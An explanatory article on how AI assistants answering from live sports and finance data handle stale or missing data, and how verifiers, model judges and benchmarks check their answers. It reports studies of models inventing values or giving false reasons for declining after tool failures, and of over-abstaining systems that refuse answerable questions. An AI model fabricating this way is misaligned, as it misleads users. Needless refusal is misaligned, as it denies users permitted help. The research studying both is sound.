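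Another version of this mistake is to deny that something exists because it isn't in the data. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about Minecraft items that the game's wiki documented only after the cut-off date of the searchable copy. When asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides, one model replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide zero. The correct answer is four. A sports assistant could make the same mistake about a player who joined the draw as a late replacement, and a shopping assistant could make it about a phone that went on sale this morning.

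### The instruction that Alibaba's team changed

The original instructions let the assistant answer without looking anything up if it was already confident of the answer. Two other failures had the same cause. When comparing the basketball players Yang Hansen and Yao Ming, the assistant added statistics for Yao that it had not retrieved. In an answer about defensive match-ups, it named specific defenders with no supporting data from its tools.

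Chen and colleagues replaced the permission with these requirements:

- Retrieve data before answering a factual question.
- Support each checkable assertion with current results from the tools.
- If the results cover only part of the question, answer that part and state what is missing.

They also specified that a statement about a gap counts as part of the answer. Otherwise, the assistant might have followed its separate instructions to be concise and cut the statement as padding. For the Harden question, the new instruction requires the assistant to say that the evidence doesn't establish whether he travelled.

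On questions the team had set aside while writing the change, the average performance score rose from 65.31 to 71.10. This gain reflects the whole instruction, so it doesn't separate the effect of disclosing gaps from that of looking things up first. The score also measures general quality, not the number of false statements.

The assistant gave only regular-season figures for Stephen Curry's career even though the instruction was already in force. A model can disclose a gap only if it has some indication that the data is incomplete.

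### Do current models admit gaps?

A model with no data to answer from may guess far more often than it declines. In a test by do Rosario and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had its reasoning mode off and no documents to search. It answered 28.6% of 1,000 factual questions correctly, declined 16.0% and got the rest wrong, so it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on about 78% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

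A guessing rate like this is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model got right. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on six of the other ten has a guessing rate of 60%. The rate is only 10% for a model that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrong on six of the other 60, although it gives the same number of wrong answers. The test also doesn't give the model a live feed, so it is mainly relevant to the "answer from memory" option.

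Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models on 300 questions that the available documents could not answer. On average, the models reported this 17.1% of the time without a search and 56.4% of the time when they received five passages from one. Seeing related passages without the answer presumably made it easier to detect that the answer was missing. But when the models could request up to two more rounds of searching, the rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed (68.5% to 69.3%). Repeated searching can lead a model to confuse one entity with another. One model correctly declined to answer about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes, and answered from that.

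Larger and more recent models were not significantly better at indicating when information was missing, although larger ones answered more questions correctly. These results are for document search. Two other studies tested tools that return records, which are closer to a data feed.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models tasks with files, databases and a local web server, and made one of the tools fail. Each task had another route to the answer, so a model could still succeed. These are some of the outcomes:

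| What the tool did | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Admitted failure or gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timed out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Asked for a login | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Refused permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Partial data was the most dangerous fault because it looked normal. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the model reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The true total was $48,750. The 38.3% is probably an underestimate, because the fault didn't change what the tool returned in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered.

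Telling the models to report missing data and never invent values reduced wrong or unsupported answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but when only some of the data was missing, the rate rose from 38% to 40%. The instruction didn't help there because, as in the Curry case, the models had no reason to think anything was missing.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how a model replies when a tool returns nothing usable and there is no other way to find the answer. They counted a reply as dishonest if it presented a value that the data couldn't support or gave a false reason for declining. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, replied dishonestly 14.1% of the time. The rate was 0% when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success, the rate was 45.3% for a value hidden behind a "redacted" label, 18.6% for out-of-date data and 3.5% for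 a tool reply cut off before the value.

That last figure seems to contradict Kaynar and colleagues, who found partial data to be the worst case, but the two studies removed different things. Sethi and colleagues removed the requested value, so its absence was easy to see. The sales table was missing rows, but the remaining numbers could still be added up, so the gap was easier to miss. A match log with a gap in the middle is like the sales table, and any total a model calculates from it will be too low.

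Models also seem unlikely to give a value with a warning, like the dated reply in the opening table. Sethi and colleagues found only one such reply among 5,111. An assistant that should give dated values will probably need an explicit instruction or a template.

Late data is even harder to handle than missing data because it looks like an answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models and found that they reliably abstained when the evidence was missing. When an altered passage supported a wrong answer, they still answered 41.6% of the questions, despite an instruction to abstain if necessary. A model has just as little reason to doubt an out-of-date score, even though no one has deliberately falsified it.

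### Telling the model that the feed has failed

Models handle a reported failure much better than a hidden one, so the program that reads the feed should report any failure. According to *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool can't detect that it has failed, so any warning has to be a prediction. A feed reader is better able to detect a failure because it can check when the last message arrived.

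Silence alone is ambiguous, since the feed may have broken or the players may be sitting down between games. Suppliers can resolve this by sending a short "still connected" message every few seconds, known as a heartbeat. If the heartbeats stop, the program can mark the record before passing it to the model:

```
{
  "status": "live updates stopped",
  "last_update": "15:42:10",
  "time_now": "15:50:10",
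  "break_points_won": { "Keller": 3, "Osei": 2 }
}
```

The explicit status matters more than the times because models act on a stated expiry far more reliably than on dates alone. Ahmed and colleagues found this with outdated guidance. The program could also put the values into a template instead of calling the model, which is safer during an outage because every reply needs the same few facts.

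Sethi and colleagues instead told the model to begin each reply with a line stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and to choose "FAILED" if the tool had not returned a usable value. Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. A program can read the line and remove it before the user sees the reply. However, every tool result in the experiment was unusable, so a model that wrote "FAILED" every time would have got a perfect score. The experiment didn't measure how often the instruction would make a model reject good data.

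### The case against caution

Needless refusals are a serious problem because the feed works most of the time. Thakur and colleagues tested a small model trained to abstain. It declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Suppose an assistant with these rates receives 1,000 questions, of which 50 are unanswerable. It would correctly decline about 27 more of the 50 than the original model, but would also decline 536 of the 950 answerable ones. Some of those refusals would be reasonable, since the search in the test missed the relevant passage for 9% of the answerable questions, but most would not.

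Do Rosario and colleagues found a milder version of this in commercial products that answer from a customer's documents. They asked each product the same 1,000 questions three times, and the documents lacked the answers to 18 of those questions.

| Product | Declined, all questions | Answered when the documents lacked the answer | Correct when it answered | Average score with a penalty of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
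| OpenAI | 3.3% | 22.2% | 98.0% | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 0.2% | 98.1% | 97.0% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 11.1% | 16.7% | 97.5% | 0.767 |

The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product came last on their own score. It declined to answer 11.1% of questions, although only 1.8% lacked an answer in the documents. In a third of its failures in earlier trial runs, it refused to give an answer even though the search had found it.

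Gemini's product almost never declined to answer, and 33 of its 53 unsupported answers were correct because the questions were about public facts that the model could recall. The score still penalised them. That penalty is harsh for a general-knowledge assistant, but it makes sense for one that reports live data, because a value recalled from memory would be right only by luck.

A fair test has to include both questions the assistant should answer and questions it shouldn't. For *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task the model should carry out and a nearly identical one it should decline or query. A model that always refuses or never refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and a model's skill at carrying out tasks did little to predict whether it stopped when it should. *LIT-RAGBench*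 (2026) likewise warns that a model that abstains more often isn't necessarily more useful.

The assistant can avoid much of this trade-off by giving the part of the answer that the data supports and withholding only the rest. It should still mention a gap only when the gap matters. If every reply ends with "this information may be out of date", users see the same warning on a two-second-old score and an eight-minute-old one, and they have no reason to keep reading it. They are more likely to notice a warning that appears only when the feed has stopped.

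### What users understand about sources and times

In Match Chat's user sessions, 19% of participants were unsure where the information came from. Baughman and colleagues report 33 participants, but their percentages fit 16 or 32, so the 19% would be only three or six people. The researchers concluded that the system should be more transparent. The sessions recorded opinions of the interface, so they can't show whether a source label or a timestamp would have changed what anyone believed.

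When Match Chat uses its closest-sentence fallback, it adds a note that the answer may be less precise. The note doesn't give the age of the data. If the program reads the feed again before choosing the sentence, the figures in it will be newer than those in a reply that took the model six seconds to write. A fan who takes the note to mean "possibly out of date" would then trust the older figures more.

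Stating when the feed recorded a score is more informative than giving a general warning. The feed recorded Keller's lead at 15:42, the fan asked at 15:50, and chat apps normally stamp each message with the time it was sent. If the reply doesn't include a time, the only one on the screen will be 15:50, next to a score from eight minutes earlier.

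## How can an answer be checked against the feed before the user sees it?

A system that saves the feed snapshot behind each answer can check the answer against it before the user sees the answer. The program or model that makes this comparison is called a verifier. Suppose the snapshot shows that Keller has converted three of nine break points and Osei two of three, and the language model writes: "Keller leads by three break points to two. She has converted half of her chances and is handling the pressure better."

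The verifier splits the answer into claims, looks for the field or calculation that bears on each one, and gives a verdict:

| Claim | Data in the snapshot | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Keller leads | 3 is more than 2 | Supported |
| The count is three to two | `break_points_won` is 3 and 2 | Supported |
| Keller has converted half of her chances | 3 ÷ 9 = 33% | Contradicted |
| Keller is handling the pressure better | No field | Unverifiable |

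The system can now delete the second sentence and publish the first, which takes no extra time. It can send the answer back to the model to correct, with a message such as "Keller converted 3 of 9". Or it can replace the answer with a filled-in template, such as "At 15:42, Keller led by three break points to two."

These checks don't need a reference answer because they compare the assistant's answer with the snapshot of the feed. If the snapshot shows Keller leading Osei three to two, "Keller, three to two" and "Osei trails by one" both pass. This suits live data because nobody can write reference answers in advance for a match that is still going on.

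Pitwall, which writes briefings during Formula 1 races, checks claims in its text against the race data. Its verifier recognises ten types of claim: the leader, a car's position, its gap to the leader, a battle between cars, pace, tyres, the safety car, the lap number, overtakes, and changes of position. Checking the last two also requires the previous snapshot, because a single snapshot can't show that one car has passed another. A text's score is the share of its claims that the data supports, and Santillana writes that the published briefings carry only claims that pass.

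### Claims that the verifier doesn't find

A verifier can check only the claims it finds in an answer. Its coverage is the share of the answer's claims that it finds, not the share of relevant facts that the answer includes.

Pitwall can find claims with a pattern matcher, which searches for set phrasings, or with a language model that reads the text. Santillana wrote the patterns to fit the system's own template sentences. In freely written texts that made 4 to 15 checkable claims, the pattern matcher found 0 to 2 per text, while the language model found 8 to 15. The pattern matcher's scores were therefore useless, with some texts getting 0% and others getting 100% based on a single claim.

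To see how low coverage hides errors, suppose that an answer makes ten claims, two of them false, and that the verifier finds two claims at random. The first is true eight times in ten. If it is, seven of the nine remaining claims are true, so:

```
chance of missing both false claims = 8/10 × 7/9 = 62%
```

In those cases the verifier marks everything it found as supported, and the answer gets a perfect score. The same calculation for higher coverage gives:

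| Claims found, out of ten | Misses both false claims | Finds both |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 2% |
| 5 | 22% | 22% |
| 8 | 2% | 62% |

Finding one false claim is enough to block an answer, but repairing it properly means finding both.

The 62% is probably too optimistic for a pattern matcher. It finds plain statements such as "Keller leads by three to two", which models usually copy correctly, but misses unusual phrasings, where invented remarks are more likely.

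A language model finds more claims, but it still sorts them into a fixed list of types. In his other Formula 1 study, Santillana asked models to explain how one driver had held off another for two laps. The data named those two drivers and noted that a team-mate had been protected, without naming the team-mate. One model wrote that the team-mate was Verstappen and added a remark about the title fight. The text got a perfect score because no claim type covered either addition.

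Extraction can also fail unnoticed. When a hosting service limited requests, Santillana's program recorded failed extractions as zero, which briefly reversed a ranking of models. A live system should treat a text with no extracted claims as unchecked, since such a text is easy to mistake for one with no errors.

Another approach is to make the model list its own claims. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested this on explanations of credit-card recommendations. The model wrote each explanation along with a list of its claims and the evidence, names and numbers behind them. Four fixed rules then checked that the evidence existed, that the names and numbers appeared in the data, and that the evidence was of the right kind. The rules can check only what the model lists. In a sample of 25 claims that people also checked, one passed only because the model had left a phrase off its list.

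### Fixed rules, trained detectors and model judges

Three kinds of checker can compare a claim with the data. Fixed rules are ordinary code that looks up a value and compares it with the claim. A groundedness detector is a model trained on thousands of texts in which people marked the unsupported statements. It estimates the probability that a new text contains one. A model judge is a general language model instructed to score the answer.

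Rules are by far the best way to check numbers, provided that the claim is already in a form that a program can test. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes an experiment with 553 planted faults in claims about tables, in which every checker received the same evidence. The rules found all 553 faults, a model judge found 61.8%, and a judge with a calculator found 57.7%. None of them raised a false alarm on 19 correct cases. The judge with the calculator scored lower because it failed to finish more often. On the 484 cases that both judges finished, it found slightly more faults than the other judge (318 against 307). Some of the judges' mistakes were basic, such as declaring that a statement held for a whole table when the evidence listed a counterexample.

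Trained models have trouble detecting false numbers that are close to the truth. *FinGround* (2026), a system for checking financial answers, detected only 71.4% of false claims when the figure was within 5% of the right one. A rule that subtracts one number from the other would expose such an error, but it needs some tolerance for rounding, or it will reject "67%" when the exact value is 66.7%. In the same study, tolerance thresholds caught 89% of the near misses but raised the false-alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) also found that models make mistakes when someone alters the numbers in a claim, and that further training on altered claims substantially reduces these mistakes.

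For errors involving names, the design of the rule matters more than the kind of checker. Gupta's rules test whether each name and number appears somewhere in the data, not whether they belong together. "Osei leads Keller by three to two" would pass if the model cited the right evidence, because the record contains both names and both numbers. The rules also always allow the numbers 0 to 3, which include both players' counts of converted break points. To catch a mix-up between players, a rule has to look up each number under the player's identifier. Pitwall's verifier does something close to this by converting each surname to the driver's three-letter code. Judges and detectors handle nicknames and alternative names better than rules do. Gupta's rules reject "Amex Blue Cash" because the card is listed in the data as `amex-bcp`.

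A rule-based check can compare two timestamps exactly, but only if the answer includes a time. "Keller leads" doesn't, so the check has to treat it as a claim about the moment of the snapshot. Unstated time periods accounted for 19% of the false claims that FinGround missed. "At 15:42, Keller led" is easier to check and less likely to become false.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compared several checkers on 2,700 texts, a third of them written from structured data. The table adds results on the same texts from *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), whose rules search the source for each value in a text and allow for near matches and simple sums. The ranking score is the chance that a checker rates a text with an error as riskier than one without, so guessing would score 0.5. The combined score (F1) reflects both the share of texts with errors that the checker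 flagged and the share of its flags that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Checker | Ranking score | Combined score | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect (large), which marks unsupported words | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.08 s |
| Grounding Probe, which reads the internal state of a 14-billion-parameter model | 0.894 | 0.763 | 0.20 s |
| Average of those two | 0.924 | 0.820 | At least 0.20 s |
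| Small model judge (3 billion parameters) | 0.661 | 0.239 | 0.04 s, on another machine |
| Value-matching rules | 0.640 | 0.556 | Not given |
| Flagging every text | 0.500 | 0.517 | None |

The last row follows from the 34.9% of texts that contained an error, and the value-matching rules barely beat it. The rules' reported combined score on texts written from structured records is much higher, at 0.776, but flagging every one of those texts would score 0.78, since about 64% of them contained an error, working back from the published rates. Looking for a number anywhere in the source is evidently a much weaker test than comparing a specific claim with a specific field, as the rules did in the experiment with 553 faults.

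The small judge did badly because it almost never reported that a text contained an error. Current large models are better judges. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to check answers about meeting transcripts, and the model detected 91.6% of the planted factual errors. On a separate set with a wider range of faults, it found 81% of the bad answers, and 85% of the answers it flagged were bad. Other models had supplied most of the reference ratings for that set, so the 81% and 85% figures partly measure agreement between models.

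High test scores may also not carry over to a live product. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of such tests, warns that how a test's errors were made limits what its scores can show. The error rate matters too, because even a good detector's alarms are often false when most answers are right. The Grounding Probe's combined score fell to about 0.40 on texts from two models that made errors in only about 10% of their texts.

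### Match Chat's judge and corrector

IBM's tennis assistant uses a model judge to check only the answers that a language model wrote. The judge scores each answer out of 100 for factualness, deducting points for altered figures, invented statistics, contradictions and wrong player names, and gives a second score for relevance to the question. Baughman and colleagues set a minimum of 80 for both. If either score is below 80, the system replaces the answer with the most relevant factual sentence that a program has generated from the feeds. In the team's test on 544 questions, 7.17% of answers failed, and the system used one of these sentences or its separate knowledge base instead.

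The relevance mark covers answers that are true but don't address the question, which claim-by-claim checking would miss. For example, if a fan asked about break-point conversions and the assistant correctly reported break-point chances instead, the answer would pass the claim check.

The judge gives the whole answer a single score, so an answer could pass with a fact wrong. For example, if the judge deducted marks in proportion, an answer with one wrong fact out of five would score 80, just enough to pass. Baughman and colleagues don't report how much the judge deducts for each error. The problem is smaller in Match Chat than it would be elsewhere, because most replies are a single sentence.

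Marking one answer at a time avoids a known problem with model judges, whose choice between two answers can depend on the order in which they appear. When Gupta asked GPT-4o which of two explanations was more useful, it chose the first in 83% of 300 comparisons, and swapping the order changed its choice for 66% of the pairs. GPT-4o didn't have the underlying data, so this result is weak evidence of how well it can check facts.

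The rule-based corrector that tidies the answer runs last, so the judge never assesses the corrected version. Changing "1 aces" to "1 ace" is safe enough, but the corrector may also reorder parts of a sentence to make it read better, which could reverse the meaning of a sentence about who beat whom. The system logs the reason for each change, which would help someone trace such an error later.

### The cost of checking and repairing

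The score can change during a check. The next table uses the earlier estimate of a new point every 40 seconds and Match Chat's average model response time of 6.42 seconds. It assumes a large model takes three seconds to judge an answer.

| What happens after the model answers | Added time | Chance that the score has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or fixed rules | Almost none | 15% |
| Trained detector | 0.1 to 0.2 s | 15% |
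| Model judge | 3 s | 21% |
| Fixed rules, then a rewrite by the model | 6.4 s | 27% |
| Model judge, a rewrite, then the judge again | 12.4 s | 38% |

Gupta's rules checked 14 claims in about nine millionths of a second because the claims arrived ready-made. If a language model has to extract the claims first, as it does for freely written briefings in Pitwall, the check takes about as long as a judge would. Better coverage therefore usually makes the user wait longer.

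Because the rules run quickly, a program can also use them to catch stale values. Just before publishing, it reads the feed again and compares the answer with the new snapshot. If Osei has converted a third break point while the model was writing, the claim "three to two" fails the check, and the program can use a template to give the new count.

*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes saving time by skipping the check for requests that don't call for facts, which made up 40% to 60% of queries. A score assistant would save much less because nearly all the questions it receives need factual answers, although it could skip the slow checks for template answers.

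Asking the model to repair its answer has had mixed results. In Gupta's experiment, one round of repair raised the share of claims that passed from 19.7% to 28.0% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 52.1% to 54.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A second round, tried only with Sonnet, made no clear difference. Part of the change came from models withdrawing claims, and the average number of passing claims in Sonnet's explanations fell from 7.15 to 6.67. The pass rates understate the quality of the explanations, because nearly all the remaining failures were claims that cited the wrong kind of evidence. After repair, only one of Sonnet's claims in 150 explanations had a number that failed the check.

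Santillana had more success by telling the model which facts it had left out as well as which claims were wrong. After a few rounds, the share of GPT-5.4 mini's claims that were supported rose from 64% to 88%. The same pattern matcher gave the feedback and scored the final answers, so the model may partly have learned to use phrases that the patterns match.

Deleting bad claims is quicker than repairing them, but it may leave little of the answer. After repair and filtering, 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no claims, compared with 1.3% of Sonnet's. A system that deletes claims needs a template for answers that have none left. An assistant can get a perfect faithfulness score by saying almost nothing, so the system also needs to measure how much useful information reaches the user.

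When a short answer about a score fails the check, having the model repair it is rarely worth the delay. A program that can give the model the right value can also put that value into a template, which avoids the risk of the model making a new mistake.

### False alarms

A verifier can also reject true claims. Pitwall's vocabulary of tyre names originally left out the hypersoft, ultrasoft and supersoft tyres, which appear about 150 times in its data for 2018 to 2021. When a text correctly named one of them, the verifier marked the claim as contradicted. Adding the names fixed these cases, but it would be safer to mark claims with unfamiliar words as unverifiable, because the words may just be missing from the vocabulary.

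Gupta's rules rejected "2400.0" because the data had "2400.00". In the sample that people also checked, the rules rejected four claims that all three reviewers accepted, and mismatches like this were the main reason. Converting both values to numbers before comparing them would fix this kind of error. More than half of FinGround's false alarms involved cautious wording such as "may" or "could potentially". Another 31% involved revised figures, where the source contained both the original and the new value. A live feed could cause the same confusion whenever it corrects a score.

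Small error rates add up in longer answers. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, and its errors are independent, it has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98^10) of rejecting at least one claim in a fully correct ten-claim answer, compared with 2% for a one-claim answer. This is a reason to delete or replace individual claims in a long summary instead of rejecting the whole text.

Templates make it easy to find a verifier's false alarms before launch. Every sentence that a program fills in correctly from the data is true, so any "contradicted" verdict is the verifier's mistake. Santillana ran this test on 207 cases and found no false alarms. When he planted errors in the sentences, the score fell from 100% to 59%. The test can't reveal problems with phrasings that the templates never use.

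### When the source is wrong

All these checks assume the snapshot is correct. They would have passed the 920 wins that Alibaba's assistant gave Kobe Bryant, because its query returned that number. Pitwall had two similar problems in its first two live races, both in the part that simulates the rest of the race and estimates each driver's chance of winning.

On lap 17 of 71 in a 2026 race in Austria, the system gave a car in eighth place, 25 seconds behind, a 55.8% chance of winning. Santillana found and fixed two causes. The estimate of the car's speed included an out-lap, when a car leaves the pits and isn't running at its typical pace, and the program counted the effect of the tyre type twice. The estimate had also relied on a single lap, so one bad measurement could shift every driver's chances. He then built a filter that combines several laps and ignores out-laps, but had not yet switched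 it on.

A week later, at the 2026 British Grand Prix, the system calculated an 89.1% chance of winning for a car in 21st place, 75.8 seconds behind the leader. Before the race, it had taken its tyre speeds from the previous year's British Grand Prix, which was wet. In that data, a lap took 108.3 seconds on hard tyres and 94.1 on medium ones, a difference of 14.2 seconds, compared with one to three seconds in dry conditions. In the simulation, a car that changed to medium tyres could therefore make up 75.8 seconds on cars with hard tyres in less than six laps, plus another lap or two to recover the time lost in the pits.

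An existing correction for tyre speeds didn't help, and the car's chance of winning came out at about 90% whatever its strategy. Santillana replaced the figures with those from the dry 2024 race, and the chance fell to 0.0%. He also added a plausibility check that rejects an earlier race as a source if its tyre types differ by more than about three to four seconds a lap. The check runs before the race, so nobody has to spot a strange result on a live screen.

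A sentence that faithfully reported either car's chances would have matched the data exactly. Pitwall's verifier might not have checked it, because none of the ten claim types covers the chance of winning.

The new check would not have prevented the error in Austria, which came from live data. A check on the results could have caught both errors, for example by holding back any estimate above 50% for a car more than 20 seconds behind. Checks on results can also reject good estimates. Late in the British race, as the safety car brought the field close together, the eventual winner's estimated chance dropped from 99.0% to 55.4% before returning to 99.5%. A rule against sudden changes would have flagged the drop, although a lead is less secure when the other cars have caught up.

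An automated news story contained a similar error in 2015, though no chat assistant was involved. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* describes an Associated Press story headlined "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts", which was produced with software that writes earnings reports from a data feed. The story compared a profit of 6 cents a share with a forecast of 32 cents. Netflix had just split each share into seven, and the forecast was for the old shares. The forecast for the new shares was about 4 cents, so Netflix had beaten it. Fortune (2015) put the profit at 42 cents per old share, which is also above the 32-cent forecast. Associated Press' *Netflix delivers strong 2Q with 3.3 million more customers* (2015) correctly put the profit two cents above the forecast.

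The news agency told Splinter it didn't yet know the source of the error. If the feed supplied the old forecast, as Splinter suggested, a claim checker would have approved the story, because the two figures would both have been in the data and 6 is less than 32.

Business Insider's *Humans* quotes another mistake from the story, that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year. The price was 29% of what it had been, but after a seven-for-one split, and 0.29 × 7 is 2.03, so the shares had roughly doubled in value. The split took the price from over $700 to about $100, so a plausibility check that holds back any story after an overnight fall of more than half would have stopped this one. The check would also delay a story about a real crash until someone had looked at it.

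A second source can expose errors that look plausible, but only if the checker weighs the two sources sensibly. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) cites a test on company filings in which adding unreliable structured facts to the evidence lowered one measure of accuracy for most detectors, by as much as 84%. Model judges favored the structured facts over the text of the filings. An assistant whose judge had the same bias would accept a faulty feed over a correct match report.

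Many wrong values look normal. A program can reject a record in which Osei has converted four of three break points, but checking whether a score is possible in tennis won't reveal that it is one point out of date.

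## How often are assistants wrong on test questions whose answers keep changing?

Testers usually measure how often an assistant is wrong by comparing its replies with gold answers, which are reference answers produced by people or a trusted query. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) calls a question time-sensitive if it has a verifiable answer that can change over time. The gold answer to such a question may be wrong by the time a tester uses it.

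Suppose a tester writes the question "Who has converted more break points, Keller or Osei?" at 15:35, with the gold answer "They are level, with two each." Keller converts a third at 15:38. At 15:42, the grader marks "Keller, by three to two" wrong and gives full credit to an assistant still using the old record.

In *LiveSearch*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly gold answers to finance questions expire. They looked up the answers to the same 109 questions, such as a share's latest closing price, on three consecutive days in September 2026. Over the three days, 76 of the answers (70%) changed at least once. On the second day, 66 of the first day's answers were wrong, even with an allowance for small differences. Four of those 66 were right again on the third day.

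### Three ways to grade a changing answer

| Approach | How it works | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the data | The assistant answers from a saved snapshot, so the gold answer stays the same | Whether the assistant would have fetched a fresh value, and whether the feed was on time |
| Store a query | A program looks up the gold answer at about the time the assistant replies | Errors in the query or its source, and changes between the two lookups |
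| Collect new questions each day | Testers write questions about that day's events and use them once | Whether the assistant notices that an answer it gave earlier has changed |

Freezing the data is the easiest way to compare two models fairly, because both receive the same input. But with frozen data, an assistant that never rereads the feed will do as well as one that reads it for every question.

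A stored query returns the current answer, but the result depends on when the grader runs it. If the grader looks up a tennis score six seconds after the assistant does, and the score changes every 40 seconds on average, there is a 14% chance that the two scores differ. A perfect assistant would then score only about 86%. The grader could run the query just before and just after the assistant's lookup, and set aside any question where the two results differ. Most published tests avoid the problem by choosing values that change once a day or less.

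The stored query may also read the same feed as the assistant. The gold answer then repeats any error in the feed, so the test measures whether the assistant's answers match the feed, not whether they are correct.

Graders also need a rule for answers that are close but not exact. In the *LiveSearch* data, the opening price of one Hong Kong share fell from 0.039 to 0.038 Hong Kong dollars, but the gold answer was 0.04 on all three days. Wider margins allow for legitimate differences between sources, but also accept prices that are slightly out of date.

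A model is unlikely to have memorised the answers to questions that are new each day. RealTime QA, an early test of this kind, took about 30 questions a week from news quizzes, according to *OKBench* (2025). One day's questions may be harder than the next day's, so the score can change even if the assistant hasn't.

### FreshQA, CRAG and the speed of change

Two older tests introduced grouping questions by how fast their answers change. FreshQA (2023) has about 600 questions, grouped by whether their answers never change, change slowly or change fast, with a fourth group for questions with false premises. People update its gold answers by hand. CRAG (2024) also has four groups, which *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as real-time, fast-changing, slow-changing and stable.

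The groups matter because an overall score can hide a serious weakness. If 80% of the questions have stable answers and an assistant gets all of those right, it will score 90% overall even if it gets half of the questions whose answers change wrong.

The best-known CRAG results are now only of historical interest. *DynaRAG* (2026) gives them as about 34% accuracy for GPT-4 alone and about 44% with basic retrieval. Researchers still use CRAG's saved web pages, partly because the pages don't change. *When Does Streaming Tool Use Help?* (2026) uses them, but one of its main measures excludes many questions with changing answers because the reference answer doesn't appear word for word in the pages.

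*How often do Answers Change?* (2026) describes a newer collection of 4,891 questions, some of them from FreshQA. The collection replaces the broad groups with an expected time until the answer changes. It also records whether the rate of change depends on the circumstances, as it does for a tennis score.

### Queries on live football data

*SPORTSQL* (Martinez, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant for English Premier League football and a test for it, DSQABench. Few published tests come closer to a live feed. The data comes from Fantasy Premier League, an online game that awards points for what footballers do in real matches. A program updates the main tables every night and fetches details, such as a player's last five games, when a question needs them. The language model writes an SQL query using the names of the tables and columns, without access to the values in them.

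The researchers started from 180 question templates, reworded each one, and filled in names and numbers to make 1,793 questions. Each question comes with a query written by a person, its answer, and a snapshot of the database. The grader compares the results of the assistant's query with those of the person's query, because differently worded queries can return the same data.

GPT-4o's answer matched the gold answer exactly on 80.5% of the questions with a single value as the answer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's did on 76.2%. On the 398 questions that needed a table, they scored 0.75 and 0.69 out of 1. Accuracy depended heavily on what the query had to do:

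| Task | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Look up values | List all the goalkeepers | 100% |
| Sort | Rank the clubs by points | 97.6% |
| Calculate and compare | Whether Haaland outscored Salah last season | 96.3% |
| Compare and sort | | 30.3% |
| Look up, filter and calculate | Average pass accuracy of midfielders under 23 | 22.3% |
| Combine or rearrange tables | | 15.4% |

The system correctly answered 93% of one-step queries, 67% of two-step queries, and about half of the longest. The overall score of 80% therefore depends on the mix of questions, and an app whose users mostly ask about top scorers would do better. The test questions came from about 180 templates, each of which produced around ten, so only about 180 questions are independent. Misinterpreting one template can make all ten answers wrong, so a few templates may account for some of the lowest scores.

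Both models are old, but the pattern probably still holds. A newer Alibaba model specialised for sports also did much better on routine questions than on harder ones.

DSQABench grades the data the query returns, so it can't detect when a model retrieves the right number but describes it misleadingly. The system's ranked lists can also leave out tied players.

### Following a game over many turns

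Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MARS-Bench*, tested how well models follow a game over a long conversation, using play-by-play text from 120 basketball and ice hockey games. Each model received a game in pieces, five per quarter or period, and had to keep track of the score. Depending on the task, it also had to find earlier events, count lead changes, or answer unrelated maths questions. The conversations averaged 33 turns.

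Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score, 72.4 out of 100. That average includes the maths and a test of formatting instructions, so the model's score of 87.1 for retrieving facts from earlier in the game is more relevant here. GPT-4o scored 31.3 on the same task.

Most models did worse when the researchers divided the same text into more turns, and worse again when they waited until later in the game to ask about the first quarter. Early mistakes also made later scores less accurate, presumably because the models calculated each new score from the previous one. A score feed prevents this by supplying the running total, so the result applies mainly to assistants that read a log.

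Because the games were already over and the text was complete and in the right order, the test provides no evidence about late or missing data. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Financial data after the market closes

Two tests in finance use stored queries. For the first, *FINSEARCHCOMP* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), 70 finance professionals wrote and checked 635 questions. Some ask for current values, such as a share price or an exchange rate, and each of those questions comes with code that fetches the reference answer from a financial data service.

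In August 2025, researchers tested 21 chatbots and models. On questions about current values in global markets, Grok 4 got 87.3% right and GPT-5-Thinking 76.9%, while human experts with search tools got 100%. The test grades only the final answer, as *FinFIRST* (2026) points out, so a lucky guess would count as correct. However, most models without search got nothing right, which suggests that lucky guesses were rare.

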